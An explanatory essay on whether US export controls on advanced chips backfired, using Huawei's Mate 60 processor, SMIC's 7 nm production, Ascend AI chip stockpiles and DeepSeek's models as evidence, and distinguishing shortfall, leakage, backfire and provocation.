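# Did Huawei's Mate 60 and DeepSeek show US chip controls backfiring?

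## The US chip controls and what it would mean for them to backfire

Since 2019 the United States has used export controls to restrict China's access to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. These rules require sellers to get a US government licence, which is often refused, before shipping listed goods or technology to listed buyers or countries. The official reason is military, because advanced chips are used in weapons systems and to train artificial intelligence.

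Two Chinese products set off a continuing debate over whether the controls were working. In August 2023 the telecoms company Huawei released a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a Chinese-made chip more advanced than US officials had meant to allow. Around the turn of 2025 the start-up DeepSeek published AI models that came close to the best American ones. Some observers took these products as proof that the controls had failed, or had even made China stronger. Others concluded from the same products that the controls worked and needed tightening.

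### How chips get made, and why AI needs so many

Making an advanced chip usually takes at least two companies. One designs the circuit, using specialised software that comes mostly from American firms. Huawei does this through its design arm, HiSilicon. The other company, called a foundry, manufactures the chip. TSMC in Taiwan is the leading foundry, and SMIC is the most advanced one in mainland China. A foundry builds circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, using machines that deposit material, etch it away and inspect the result. It prints each layer's pattern with light, a step called lithography. It then cuts the wafer into dies, and a finished chip contains one or more of these.

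Chip manufacturing generations, called nodes, are named in nanometres (nm). The number is now only a label, but a smaller one still means denser and more capable chips. Much of the policy concerns two kinds of lithography machine, the older DUV and the newer EUV. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it has never sold one to China. A foundry can still make 7 nm chips with DUV machines by splitting a fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them over each other. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas compares this to building up a detailed image from several simple stencils. TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips without EUV by 2018, as Gregory Allen noted in CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* (2023).

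The yield, or share of dies that work, is usually what suffers. A foundry pays for the whole wafer however many good dies come off it. Allen's CSIS paper uses round figures of $10,000 for a 7 nm wafer and 550 phone chips per wafer. Each working chip then costs about $18 if every die works and $36 if half do. AI chips are much larger than phone chips, so fewer fit on a wafer and a single defect spoils more silicon. A country may therefore be able to make an advanced chip but not to make many of them at a tolerable price.

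Training a leading AI model takes a large number of chips. GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 graphics processors, the type of chip that does most AI work, according to Harithas's CSIS paper. Elon Musk's company xAI then assembled about 100,000 in Memphis, and a single leading model may need millions by 2030. The chips also have to exchange data quickly, and each needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply it with data. So a government can slow a rival's AI by restricting the chips, the memory or the machines used to make them, even if the rival already has some good chips.

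### The rules from 2019 to 2026

On 16 May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List. Organisations on the list may not receive controlled goods without a licence. The grounds included alleged breaches of US sanctions on Iran and alleged obstruction of justice, and the rule did not yet target chips specifically.

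The listing left a large gap that let Huawei keep designing its own chips with American software and foreign foundries keep making them with American machines. In May 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce extended the licence requirement to those chips, a change set out in its *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*. Huawei could still buy foreign chips that other companies had designed, and it bought many. That August the department closed that gap too, for any chip that depended on US technology, with its *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*.

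In December 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce added SMIC to the Entity List and announced that it would presumptively deny licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020) quotes an official who called this a "forward-looking technology redline". Very little was "uniquely required" for these chips, because almost every machine that makes 7 nm chips also makes 14 nm chips. Industry sources told Allen that reuse rates were sometimes above 90 per cent. Between November 2020 and April 2021 Commerce approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for SMIC's suppliers.

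On 7 October 2022 the United States extended its chip controls from particular companies to the whole of China. The new rules required licences for advanced AI chips bound for China, and for equipment going to any Chinese factory that makes logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at 14 or 16 nm or below (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). Americans also needed a licence to help such factories. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment the United States does not, brought in their own controls only in July and September 2023 respectively.

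Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, responded with the A800 and H800, made for the Chinese market. These matched the processing power of its restricted chips but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which kept them under the legal limit. In October 2023 Commerce dropped connection speed as a criterion and added a limit on performance density, roughly the processing power per unit area of silicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) also extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. In December 2024 Commerce added controls on HBM and 24 more types of manufacturing equipment, and put 140 new names on the Entity List.

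After that, US policy alternated between tightening and loosening. The outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned it in May. In April 2025 Washington halted sales of Nvidia's H20, another chip designed to comply with the limits, and three months later it reversed the decision, according to Brooke Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the US government received a 25 per cent fee. A January 2026 rule put this into effect by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, the legal news site JD Supra reported.

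In July 2026 a senior Commerce official told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping the approved chips, and its chief executive gave no reason, as The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported. A new rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres outside China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the whole period as expansion "in fits and starts", which seems fair.

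### What Washington said it wanted

The controls announced in October 2022 had the fairly narrow stated aim of restricting China's ability to buy or make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". Officials said they were worried about the chips' use in weapons of mass destruction, faster military decision-making and human rights abuses.

Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a much broader aim. The United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022) he said it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Allen reads the October rules as more ambitious still, with officials hoping to push Chinese chipmaking back to a level before 14 nm by cutting off spare parts, maintenance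 and advice.

By December 2024 the controls had two official objectives. One was to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare. The other, stated in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), was to impair "an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem", meaning a chip industry that China could run without foreigners. If the controls built that industry up, they produced the opposite of a declared goal.

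### Four claims that sound alike

People who say that the controls "aren't working" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

People who say the controls backfired may mean a *shortfall*, in which the controls achieve less than their stated aim. Showing this only requires comparing the result with the aim. Commerce set a limit of 10 nm for SMIC in December 2020, but SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022, so the controls fell short of that aim. It is much harder to show a shortfall against Sullivan's aim of keeping as large a lead as possible, because nobody knows how large that lead could have been.

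Whether the controls seem to be working can also depend on the measure used. Harithas thinks national chip totals are the wrong measure, because China only needs enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up, and it could probably manage that for now. The totals make the controls look successful, since Harithas estimated that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. Without an agreed measure, analysts swing between strong praise and harsh criticism of the controls from month to month.

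A separate complaint is that the controls *leak*, meaning that controlled goods, or the use of them, reach China despite the rules. Evidence of a leak could include shipping records or a banned part found inside a product. But a lot of American technology reached China legally. Huawei bought much of its stockpile while the purchases were still allowed, and Commerce licensed large sales to SMIC. A few hundred smuggled chips would show only that enforcement is imperfect, while enough to fill a 100,000-chip cluster would undo a good part of the policy.

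*Backfire* is the strongest claim and the hardest to establish. It means that China ends up more capable than it would have been without the controls, so showing it requires an estimate of where China would be if the United States had kept selling. SMIC's improvement since 2019 is not enough evidence, because SMIC would have improved anyway. China set up its state chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. However, Allen dates a real change to the years after 2018, when US action against Huawei and another telecoms firm, ZTE, turned self-sufficiency from an industrial priority into a national security one.

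Without the controls, China would also have had more access to foreign chipmaking equipment and manufacturing. Industry sources told Allen that ASML was ready to ship EUV machines to China before the Dutch government stopped it, and TSMC would presumably still be making Huawei's chips. The controls backfired only if the extra money, urgency and captive customers that Chinese firms gained outweigh these losses.

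The last is *provocation*, meaning that the controls cause China to retaliate or become more hostile. The evidence has to show what the Chinese government did, when it did it, and whether some other dispute would have led it to do the same. Controls can provoke China without backfiring, because a government has good reason to retaliate against a measure that is hurting it.

Allen was writing within weeks of the Mate 60's release, when Chinese state media were announcing that "extreme suppression by the US has failed". In his CSIS paper, Allen accepts that the phone's chip was a real breakthrough. Chinese progress may show that the controls are not achieving everything their designers wanted. The controls may also be strategically useless, but the first conclusion does not imply the second. In the terms used here, the first is a shortfall. The second needs a counterfactual, as backfire does,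 because calling a control useless means saying that China would be in about the same place without it.

### The verdict depends on the year

Even if we knew exactly what would have happened without the controls, whether they backfired could depend on when we made the comparison. Suppose country A stops selling chips to country B, whose capability would have risen by one point a year with imports. The control freezes B's capability for two years, after which it grows at the old rate, two points behind. But the ban also creates a domestic supplier, which adds two points a year from year eight.

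| Year | B's level with imports | B's level under the control | Verdict at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | The control works |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | The control works |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | No difference |
| 12 | 12 | 14 | The control backfired |

The control is the same in every row, but an analyst who called it a success in year eight, based on eight years of good data, would soon be wrong. The year-twelve verdict isn't final either. If the total over time matters (because an army uses its chips every year), B only makes up its accumulated losses in year sixteen. If the decisive technology arrives in year six, A may not care about any of the later rows. And if B's supplier would have emerged in year ten without the ban, then the ban gave A its delay without causing B's later gains.

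Analysts disagree about whether the controls will hold China back more in the near term or later. Harithas expects China to cope in the near term with smuggled chips, chips modified for the Chinese market and domestic chips, but to run short later, when a leading model needs millions of them. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* (2025), expect nearly the reverse. They think the controls set China back briefly and are "at best a short-term palliative", because China, under pressure, will find workarounds and perhaps leapfrog the current technology.

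### Two readings of the same evidence

The Shivakumar paper presents a measured version of the backfire view, which holds that the evidence shows the controls are self-defeating. It argues that they deprive American and allied firms of the Chinese revenue that pays for research, and give China a reason to replace those firms permanently. The paper still treats keeping the most advanced technology from China as sensible, but argues that controls cannot replace domestic investment.

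On the tightening view, the same evidence shows that the controls are useful but late, narrow or badly enforced. Allen provides much of the case for this view with the "uniquely required" clause and the long wait for Japan and the Netherlands. But Allen is not confident that more of the same would be enough, and sees a clear path to shutting SMIC's advanced factories only if the US, Japan and the Netherlands impose China-wide restrictions simultaneously and without warning.

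People on both sides can fit almost any news to their view. When a Chinese company does something impressive, those who think the controls backfire say they are futile, and those who want them tightened say they have holes. When a Chinese company struggles, those who want tighter controls say the pressure is working, and the other side can answer that the real effects take ten years. Someone who argues this way may still be right, but the phone and the AI models are then not evidence for their view.

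Both views can be tested by stating beforehand what evidence would count against them. The view that the controls need tightening would be hard to defend if the United States and its allies actually cut off machines and parts and SMIC's output of advanced chips kept rising at the same pace. The backfire view would be hard to defend if, years into the drive for self-sufficiency, Chinese firms still had fewer and worse chips than they could have bought on an open market, with no sign of the gap closing.

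## Huawei's 2023 phone chip and the stockpiles behind Huawei's chips

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that analyzes chips to find out who made them and how, took one of the phones apart. The main processor, the Kirin 9000S, had a 107 mm² die. Its transistors and wiring were finer than SMIC's 14 nm process could produce but coarser than those of 5 nm chips, and TechInsights concluded that SMIC had made the chip on its second 7 nm process, N+2.

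The controls had badly hurt Huawei's phone business. Early in 2023 the company hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, down from 240 million in 2019, and it had no source of 5G chips. The Kirin 9000S brought it back into the 5G market. SMIC's production of the chip was a first for a Chinese foundry, but the chip was one manufacturing generation behind Huawei's 2020 flagship, the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made on its 5 nm process.

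### Printing 7 nm features with older machines

A DUV machine can print parallel lines as close as about 80 nm apart in one exposure, measured from centre to centre. The finest wires in SMIC's N+2 process are about 40 nm apart. A factory can print every other line and then print the ones in between, but the two sets must align to within a few nanometres.

Another method needs only one exposure to set the spacing. The factory prints a row of ridges 80 nm apart and coats them with a thin film. It etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the ridges, then dissolves the ridges. Each ridge leaves behind two thin walls, now spaced 40 nm apart, which shield the material underneath while the factory etches the pattern into it. Running the cycle twice gives four lines for every original ridge. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) of the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis traced a 32 nm grid in a later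 SMIC chip back to a printed pattern with 128 nm spacing in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*

Intel and TSMC had already made 7 nm chips this way, so the method was not a Chinese invention, as TechInsights' Dick James pointed out at the time in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*. It requires extra steps, each of which ties up a machine and adds another chance of spoiling the wafer. SMIC's 7 nm process takes more than 60 rounds of lithography, according to another SemiAnalysis report, *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* by Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023). They estimated that making 5 nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60 per cent. Since lithography is only about 30 per cent of the cost of processing a wafer, the total would rise by about 20 per cent before counting the extra dies that fail, an increase that a government can afford if it badly wants the chips.

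Slow production may be harder to fix with money. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished AI chip, compared with about three for TSMC on similar processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Slow production also slows learning, because engineers have to wait months to see whether a change has helped.

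### Where SMIC got its machines

SMIC did this with foreign equipment. Industry experts told Allen, for the 2023 CSIS paper, that China's toolmakers together could supply less than 10 per cent of the types of advanced machine used in a 7 nm factory. Huawei's engineers probably designed the chip with pirated American software.

Much of the equipment arrived legally. The "uniquely required" clause in SMIC's 2020 listing stopped almost nothing except EUV machines. The listing also covered only goods of US origin, so American firms could often ship machines from their plants in Singapore or Malaysia without a licence. The Commerce Department began refusing nearly all licences for SMIC's most advanced factories only after August 2021. SMIC's 7 nm chips were on sale by July 2022 and may have reached customers as early as July 2021.

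SMIC bought many lithography machines from ASML before the Dutch rules took effect in 2023. Industry sources told Allen for a second paper, CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025), that by December 2024 SMIC had enough DUV machines to process 85,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and below. But SMIC was short of American equipment for depositing, etching and inspecting the layers, which held its 7 nm output to about 20,000 wafers a month. The lack of inspection tools also kept yields down.

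Other Chinese companies made up the difference. Two chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought American machines after telling the sellers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm and had no connection with Huawei. They had too few customers to use all the machines, and some never ran. According to Allen's sources, the two firms and a Huawei factory in Dongguan transferred equipment to SMIC in a deal negotiated in late 2024 and completed in early 2025. The original sales may have complied with the rules, but moving the machines to SMIC without a new licence broke them.

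The October 2022 controls can't have set off the work that led to the Kirin 9000S, though they may have affected how fast SMIC finished it. SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, before its own listing and more than two years before those controls. Its earliest 7 nm products were chips for mining cryptocurrency, which are easier to make than phone processors because they contain little dense memory. Allen thinks that in 2021 SMIC needed practice with the machines it had, and not necessarily more machines.

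### What people took the phone to prove

Chinese state media said the phone showed "how ineffective Washington's tech sanctions have been", and they had a point, measured against Washington's own 10 nm limit. Two weeks after the launch, Patel and two colleagues at SemiAnalysis reached a similar verdict in a report subtitled "US Sanctions Have Failed". But they wanted more sanctions, so their report doesn't support the view that the controls backfired. It ends with a list of at least a dozen further things to restrict, including DUV machines, repairs, spare subsystems and the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography, and they thought the US and its allies could still stop China's chip industry completely.

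Raimondo played down the phone, telling a House committee in September 2023 that she had no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips at scale. In a television interview the following April, she called the chip "years behind" American ones. The second claim was true, given TSMC's long head start at 7 nm. But Patel and colleagues found that the Kirin 9000S performed about as well as Qualcomm phone chips one to two years old, because Huawei's designers had made up for some of the weakness in manufacturing.

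Later sales forecasts contradicted her claim about scale. By the time of Allen's 2023 paper, Huawei expected to sell about 40 million phones that year, roughly half of them with the new 7 nm chips, and analysts close to its suppliers were forecasting 60 million phones for 2024, most or all with such chips. If each wafer holds 550 phone chips, Allen's round figure, and 50 to 70 per cent of them work, 60 million chips would take 13,000 to 18,000 wafers a month. That is mass production, and it would have used most of the 7 nm capacity SMIC had at the end of 2024, leaving little for AI chips.

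The record best fits Allen's own view that the breakthrough was real and exposed controls that came late and had gaps. He singled out the rules that let a machine be sent to one Chinese factory but not another. The equipment that reached SMIC in early 2025 got there through that gap.

### From phone chips to AI chips

Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so larger dies are more likely to contain one. If a process leaves D defects per square centimetre, roughly e^(−DA) of the dies with area A will have none. Huawei's Ascend 910B, its main AI die of 2024, measures 666 mm², more than six times the area of the Kirin 9000S phone chip. If 70 per cent of the phone chips work, the formula predicts that only about 11 per cent of the AI dies will.

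The actual figure was apparently better than that, perhaps because AI chips contain spare circuits that can stand in for broken ones. A source told Allen that about 80 Ascend dies fit on a wafer and that 16 of them, or 20 per cent, were fully functional. SMIC's yield on Huawei's phone chips was between 50 and 70 per cent. When Nvidia moved its processors to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020, about 41.5 per cent of its dies were free of defects.

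The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that SMIC's yield on AI chips had reached about 40 per cent. Allen's sources denied it, and CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that work at reduced performance. Estimates already differed in 2023, when Patel and colleagues had heard that SMIC's process left about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. By the same formula, that would put the yield of an Ascend die at 39 per cent. SMIC doesn't publish its yield, and doubling the yield doubles output.

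SMIC planned to reach 50,000 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2025. If it used them all for Ascend dies, it would get 4 million dies a month, of which 800,000 would work at a 20 per cent yield. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, contains two such dies, so these would make 400,000 chips a month. About a quarter of the chips fail when the factory joins the dies and memory into one package, which would leave 300,000 a month, or 3.6 million a year.

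Huawei came nowhere near that in 2025, because it needed many of the same wafers for phones, computers and telecoms equipment, and SMIC had other customers. But by September 2025 *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a separate SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), had concluded that SMIC's capacity would soon stop being the main constraint. It estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, and 80,000 by 2027, so the shortage had moved to HBM.

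### The Taiwanese dies and the Korean memory

Most of the Ascend chips that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 may have used dies made by TSMC, with none made in China. TSMC had made Ascend dies for companies that were secretly buying for Huawei, in breach of US controls. Government officials told Allen that there were more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them by then. Patel and Kourabi put the total at more than 2.9 million.

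They also estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Because some models have two dies, those units contain roughly 2 million dies or somewhat more, so the TSMC stock could have covered nearly all of them even after packaging losses. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, but no outsider reliably knows how many went into finished chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, raised the possibility in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that SMIC made few or none of them.

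Huawei expected to supply up to 1 million dies in 2025 and about 1.6 million in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. A fuller version of the same report, on IEEE ComSoc's technology blog, adds that both figures include dies already in Huawei's inventory. A rising total could therefore come from Huawei using up its Taiwanese stock as well as from SMIC making more dies.

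The memory was mostly Korean, and Huawei had time to buy it legally. News of a planned US ban on HBM sales to China leaked in August 2024, but Commerce did not announce the rule until 2 December and gave sellers until the end of that month to comply. Patel and Kourabi estimate that Chinese buyers stockpiled 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these, including 7 million in the weeks between announcement and enforcement. Allen criticizes the US for giving up the surprise that the policy depended on.

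A teardown of the 910C found TSMC's dies and memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Huawei's AI chips of those years are therefore poor evidence that the controls had made China self-sufficient. They show that Huawei could design a competitive chip, which it could already do in 2019, and that a lot of foreign hardware got past the controls.

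### Huawei's chips in 2026

SMIC kept improving its 7 nm technology and used its third 7 nm process, N+3, to make the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's late-2025 phones. Ahmad and Wagner measured 113 million transistors per mm², slightly more than on TSMC's N6, a refined 7 nm process that uses EUV. In 2023 Patel and colleagues had predicted a "true 5nm" Huawei chip by 2025 or 2026, with more than 130 million transistors per mm². The new process arrived on time but was less dense than they predicted. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC's next process could match TSMC's 5 nm, which Huawei was using in 2020.

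The chip does less well on performance, running about as fast as top Android phones from three years earlier. Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core, using less than a quarter of the electricity. Ahmad and Wagner nevertheless see the spread of know-how as a risk to the controls. On government orders, SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, which makes restrictions on SMIC alone less useful.

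Huawei's next phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, gets round the limits of DUV by stacking one die on another. Huawei says this gives it 55 per cent more transistors per mm² without a new manufacturing process (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*). The figure includes the transistors in both layers but the area of only one, so it can't be compared with the density of an ordinary chip. Even so, the investment firm Bernstein thinks the chip has cut Apple's lead from about four years to three, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Huawei does not plan to use the technique in its AI chips until 2030.

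Die size is still the problem for AI chips. In March, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged N+3 unsuitable for them because yields on such large dies would be too low. Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggested that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could give reasonable yields. Huawei's 2026 AI chip, the Ascend 950, takes this approach, using two dies of about 400 mm² where the 910C had two of 666 mm². At a defect rate where 20 per cent of the larger dies work, about 38 per cent of the smaller ones would. The smaller dies reduce speed, and McGuire notes that on paper the 950 has less processing power than the chip it replaces.

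Huawei has also found a partial answer to the memory shortage. In September 2025 Patel and Kourabi's team at SemiAnalysis expected Ascend production to fall in 2026, because Chinese factories could supply enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Half of them use slower memory that the SemiAnalysis team had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models.

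| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

If the estimate is right, about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 chips use Chinese memory, and the 950s should depend much more on SMIC than the 910C did. That is a substantial change from 2025. It also suggests that forecasts can be wrong to assume one missing part will stop production, although the slower memory limits what the chips are good for. The split is uncertain, and Epoch AI describes its smuggling figures as speculative.

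Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. Measured in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is therefore less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 per cent given the uncertainty in the estimate. McGuire reached a similar figure in December 2025. Under his deliberately generous assumptions, Huawei's share falls from 5 per cent in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. These comparisons use paper specifications. In practice, Huawei's very large clusters may narrow the gap, but its weaker software probably widens it.

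Huawei would have trailed Nvidia even without the controls, so its small output relative to Nvidia's does not by itself show that they held China back. A better comparison is between what China makes and what it might have bought. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. A fifth of its 2026 output would be about 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80 per cent of China's AI computing power, which would put China's total production at around 1.1 million. Revenue is a crude guide to computing power, and China's share might have shrunk as American demand grew. But the gap is about fourfold, even without counting the chips Huawei might have made at TSMC.

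Huawei's position at home looks much stronger. Its chairman Eric Xu claims that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (*Глава Huawei*, 2026). That reflects Nvidia's absence more than Huawei's production capacity, since Nvidia's chief executive has described the company's share there as zero. In September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next AI chip by nine months, and admitted at the same event that it could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

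## DeepSeek's models and the smuggling of AI chips

DeepSeek is an AI laboratory in Hangzhou owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1, which builds on V3, is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded on Apple's US store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. In the 2025 CSIS paper, Allen judged the models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024. The cost was the bigger shock, because DeepSeek seemed to have nearly caught up for less than $6 million.

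### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chip (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). It multiplied that by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get a training cost of $5.576 million. The numbers are consistent with each other. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s could supply the 2.664 million GPU-hours used for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, in 54 days.

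The $5.6 million figure is the price of one successful training run. DeepSeek said it excludes earlier research and trial experiments, and it also doesn't cover salaries or the further training that produced R1. SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had about 60,000 Nvidia chips and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. That is nearly 300 times as much, though servers last for years and can train many models. At the same average price per chip, V3's cluster alone would have cost about $56 million to buy. A company that already knew how to train V3 might repeat the final run for $5.6 million in rent, but working out the method takes many more experiments, some of which fail.

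### The year of the H800

The A800 and H800, whose slower connections kept them within the October 2022 limits, surprised US officials. According to Allen's government sources, officials expected Chinese buyers to be left with the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to design anything better that complied. They didn't realise that Nvidia could alter finished chips. Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its processors so that it can switch off faulty parts, and it turned the A100 into the A800 by blowing some of those fuses. The H800, based on the newer H100, needed only minor re-engineering.

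Officials had understood the gap by December 2022, but Commerce did not close it until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over that year exceeded $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI chips. Hardly anyone smuggled AI chips on a large scale in this period, because the legal ones were nearly as good.

DeepSeek had a reason to lie about its hardware if it used H100s, because those chips were banned. But V3's design suits the H800, which is slower at moving data between chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that moved data while the chips were still calculating, which avoided almost all of the delay. Nvidia also gave DeepSeek technical support in getting more out of its H800s, according to a US congressman's letter reported in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). The hardware used for R1 is less certain, because some Chinese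 media reported that DeepSeek trained it on H100s.

V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rules fell short, but it doesn't show much about what better-drafted rules would have done. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim point out in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that if Commerce had acted faster, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, which has 6.7 times less processing power than the H100.

### Did scarcity make Chinese AI better?

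A week after R1's release, John Villasenor made the best-known case for backfire in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), arguing that "scarcity fosters innovation". He reasoned that American engineers could always add more chips, so they had less reason to use them efficiently, while Chinese engineers had no choice. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, likewise called China's efficiency gains a direct response to the restrictions. On this argument, the controls backfired only if chips were scarce, the scarcity caused the gains, and the gains are worth more than the lost computing power.

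DeepSeek had fewer chips than its American rivals but was fairly well equipped by most other standards. High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls, and only four other Chinese companies had as many. V3 ran on chips that Nvidia had sold legally, but DeepSeek expected to have trouble getting more.

It's harder to say how much of the efficiency came from scarcity. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 11 times as many GPU-hours (30.84 million) to reach similar or worse results. Most of that difference probably comes from V3's design, called mixture of experts. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on each piece of text, while Llama uses all 405 billion, about 11 times as many. Google researchers were publishing on this design in 2017, before the controls,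 so it wasn't a response to them. The software that compensated for the H800's slow connections is much more likely to have been a response, because engineers with H100s would have had less need for it.

Efficiency was also improving everywhere. Lin and Heim say that better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months for twelve years. They add that if scarcity drove innovation, start-ups with few chips would be leading the field. This argument seems to overlook that most start-ups also lack DeepSeek's money and staff. Their stronger argument is that researchers find efficient methods by running experiments, which require chips.

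The last premise is the weakest. A lab gains from the controls only if scarcity raises what it gets from each chip by a larger factor than the controls cut its supply of chips. The figures for Huawei suggest that China is making about a quarter of the computing power it could have bought in 2026, which would be a fourfold cut before counting smuggled and rented chips. To offset that, scarcity would have to produce a fourfold improvement on top of the normal trend, or about 16 months of extra progress at RAND's rate.

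Even that would not put China ahead of the United States if American labs could copy the methods, and DeepSeek publishes many of its own. Allen found that US companies had already discovered some of these methods privately, though others were new. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, argued in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that V3's cost fit an existing downward trend. He expected companies to spend any savings on training smarter models, which favours whoever has more chips. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and would benefit if DeepSeek had fewer chips, but his argument doesn't depend on trusting him.

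DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is good evidence that the controls hurt, but weaker evidence that they didn't backfire, since a company can notice the harm from a shortage without noticing what it learned as a result. Liang's statement also doesn't rule out Villasenor's longer-term worry that China may eventually make plenty of good chips and still have engineers in the habit of using them efficiently.

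### DeepSeek V4 and the gap with American models

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, reported that it came with "full support" from Huawei chips. DeepSeek had tested one of V4's main techniques for dividing work among processors on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, according to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026). The test shows that Huawei's chips can run the technique, but not that DeepSeek trained V4 on them.

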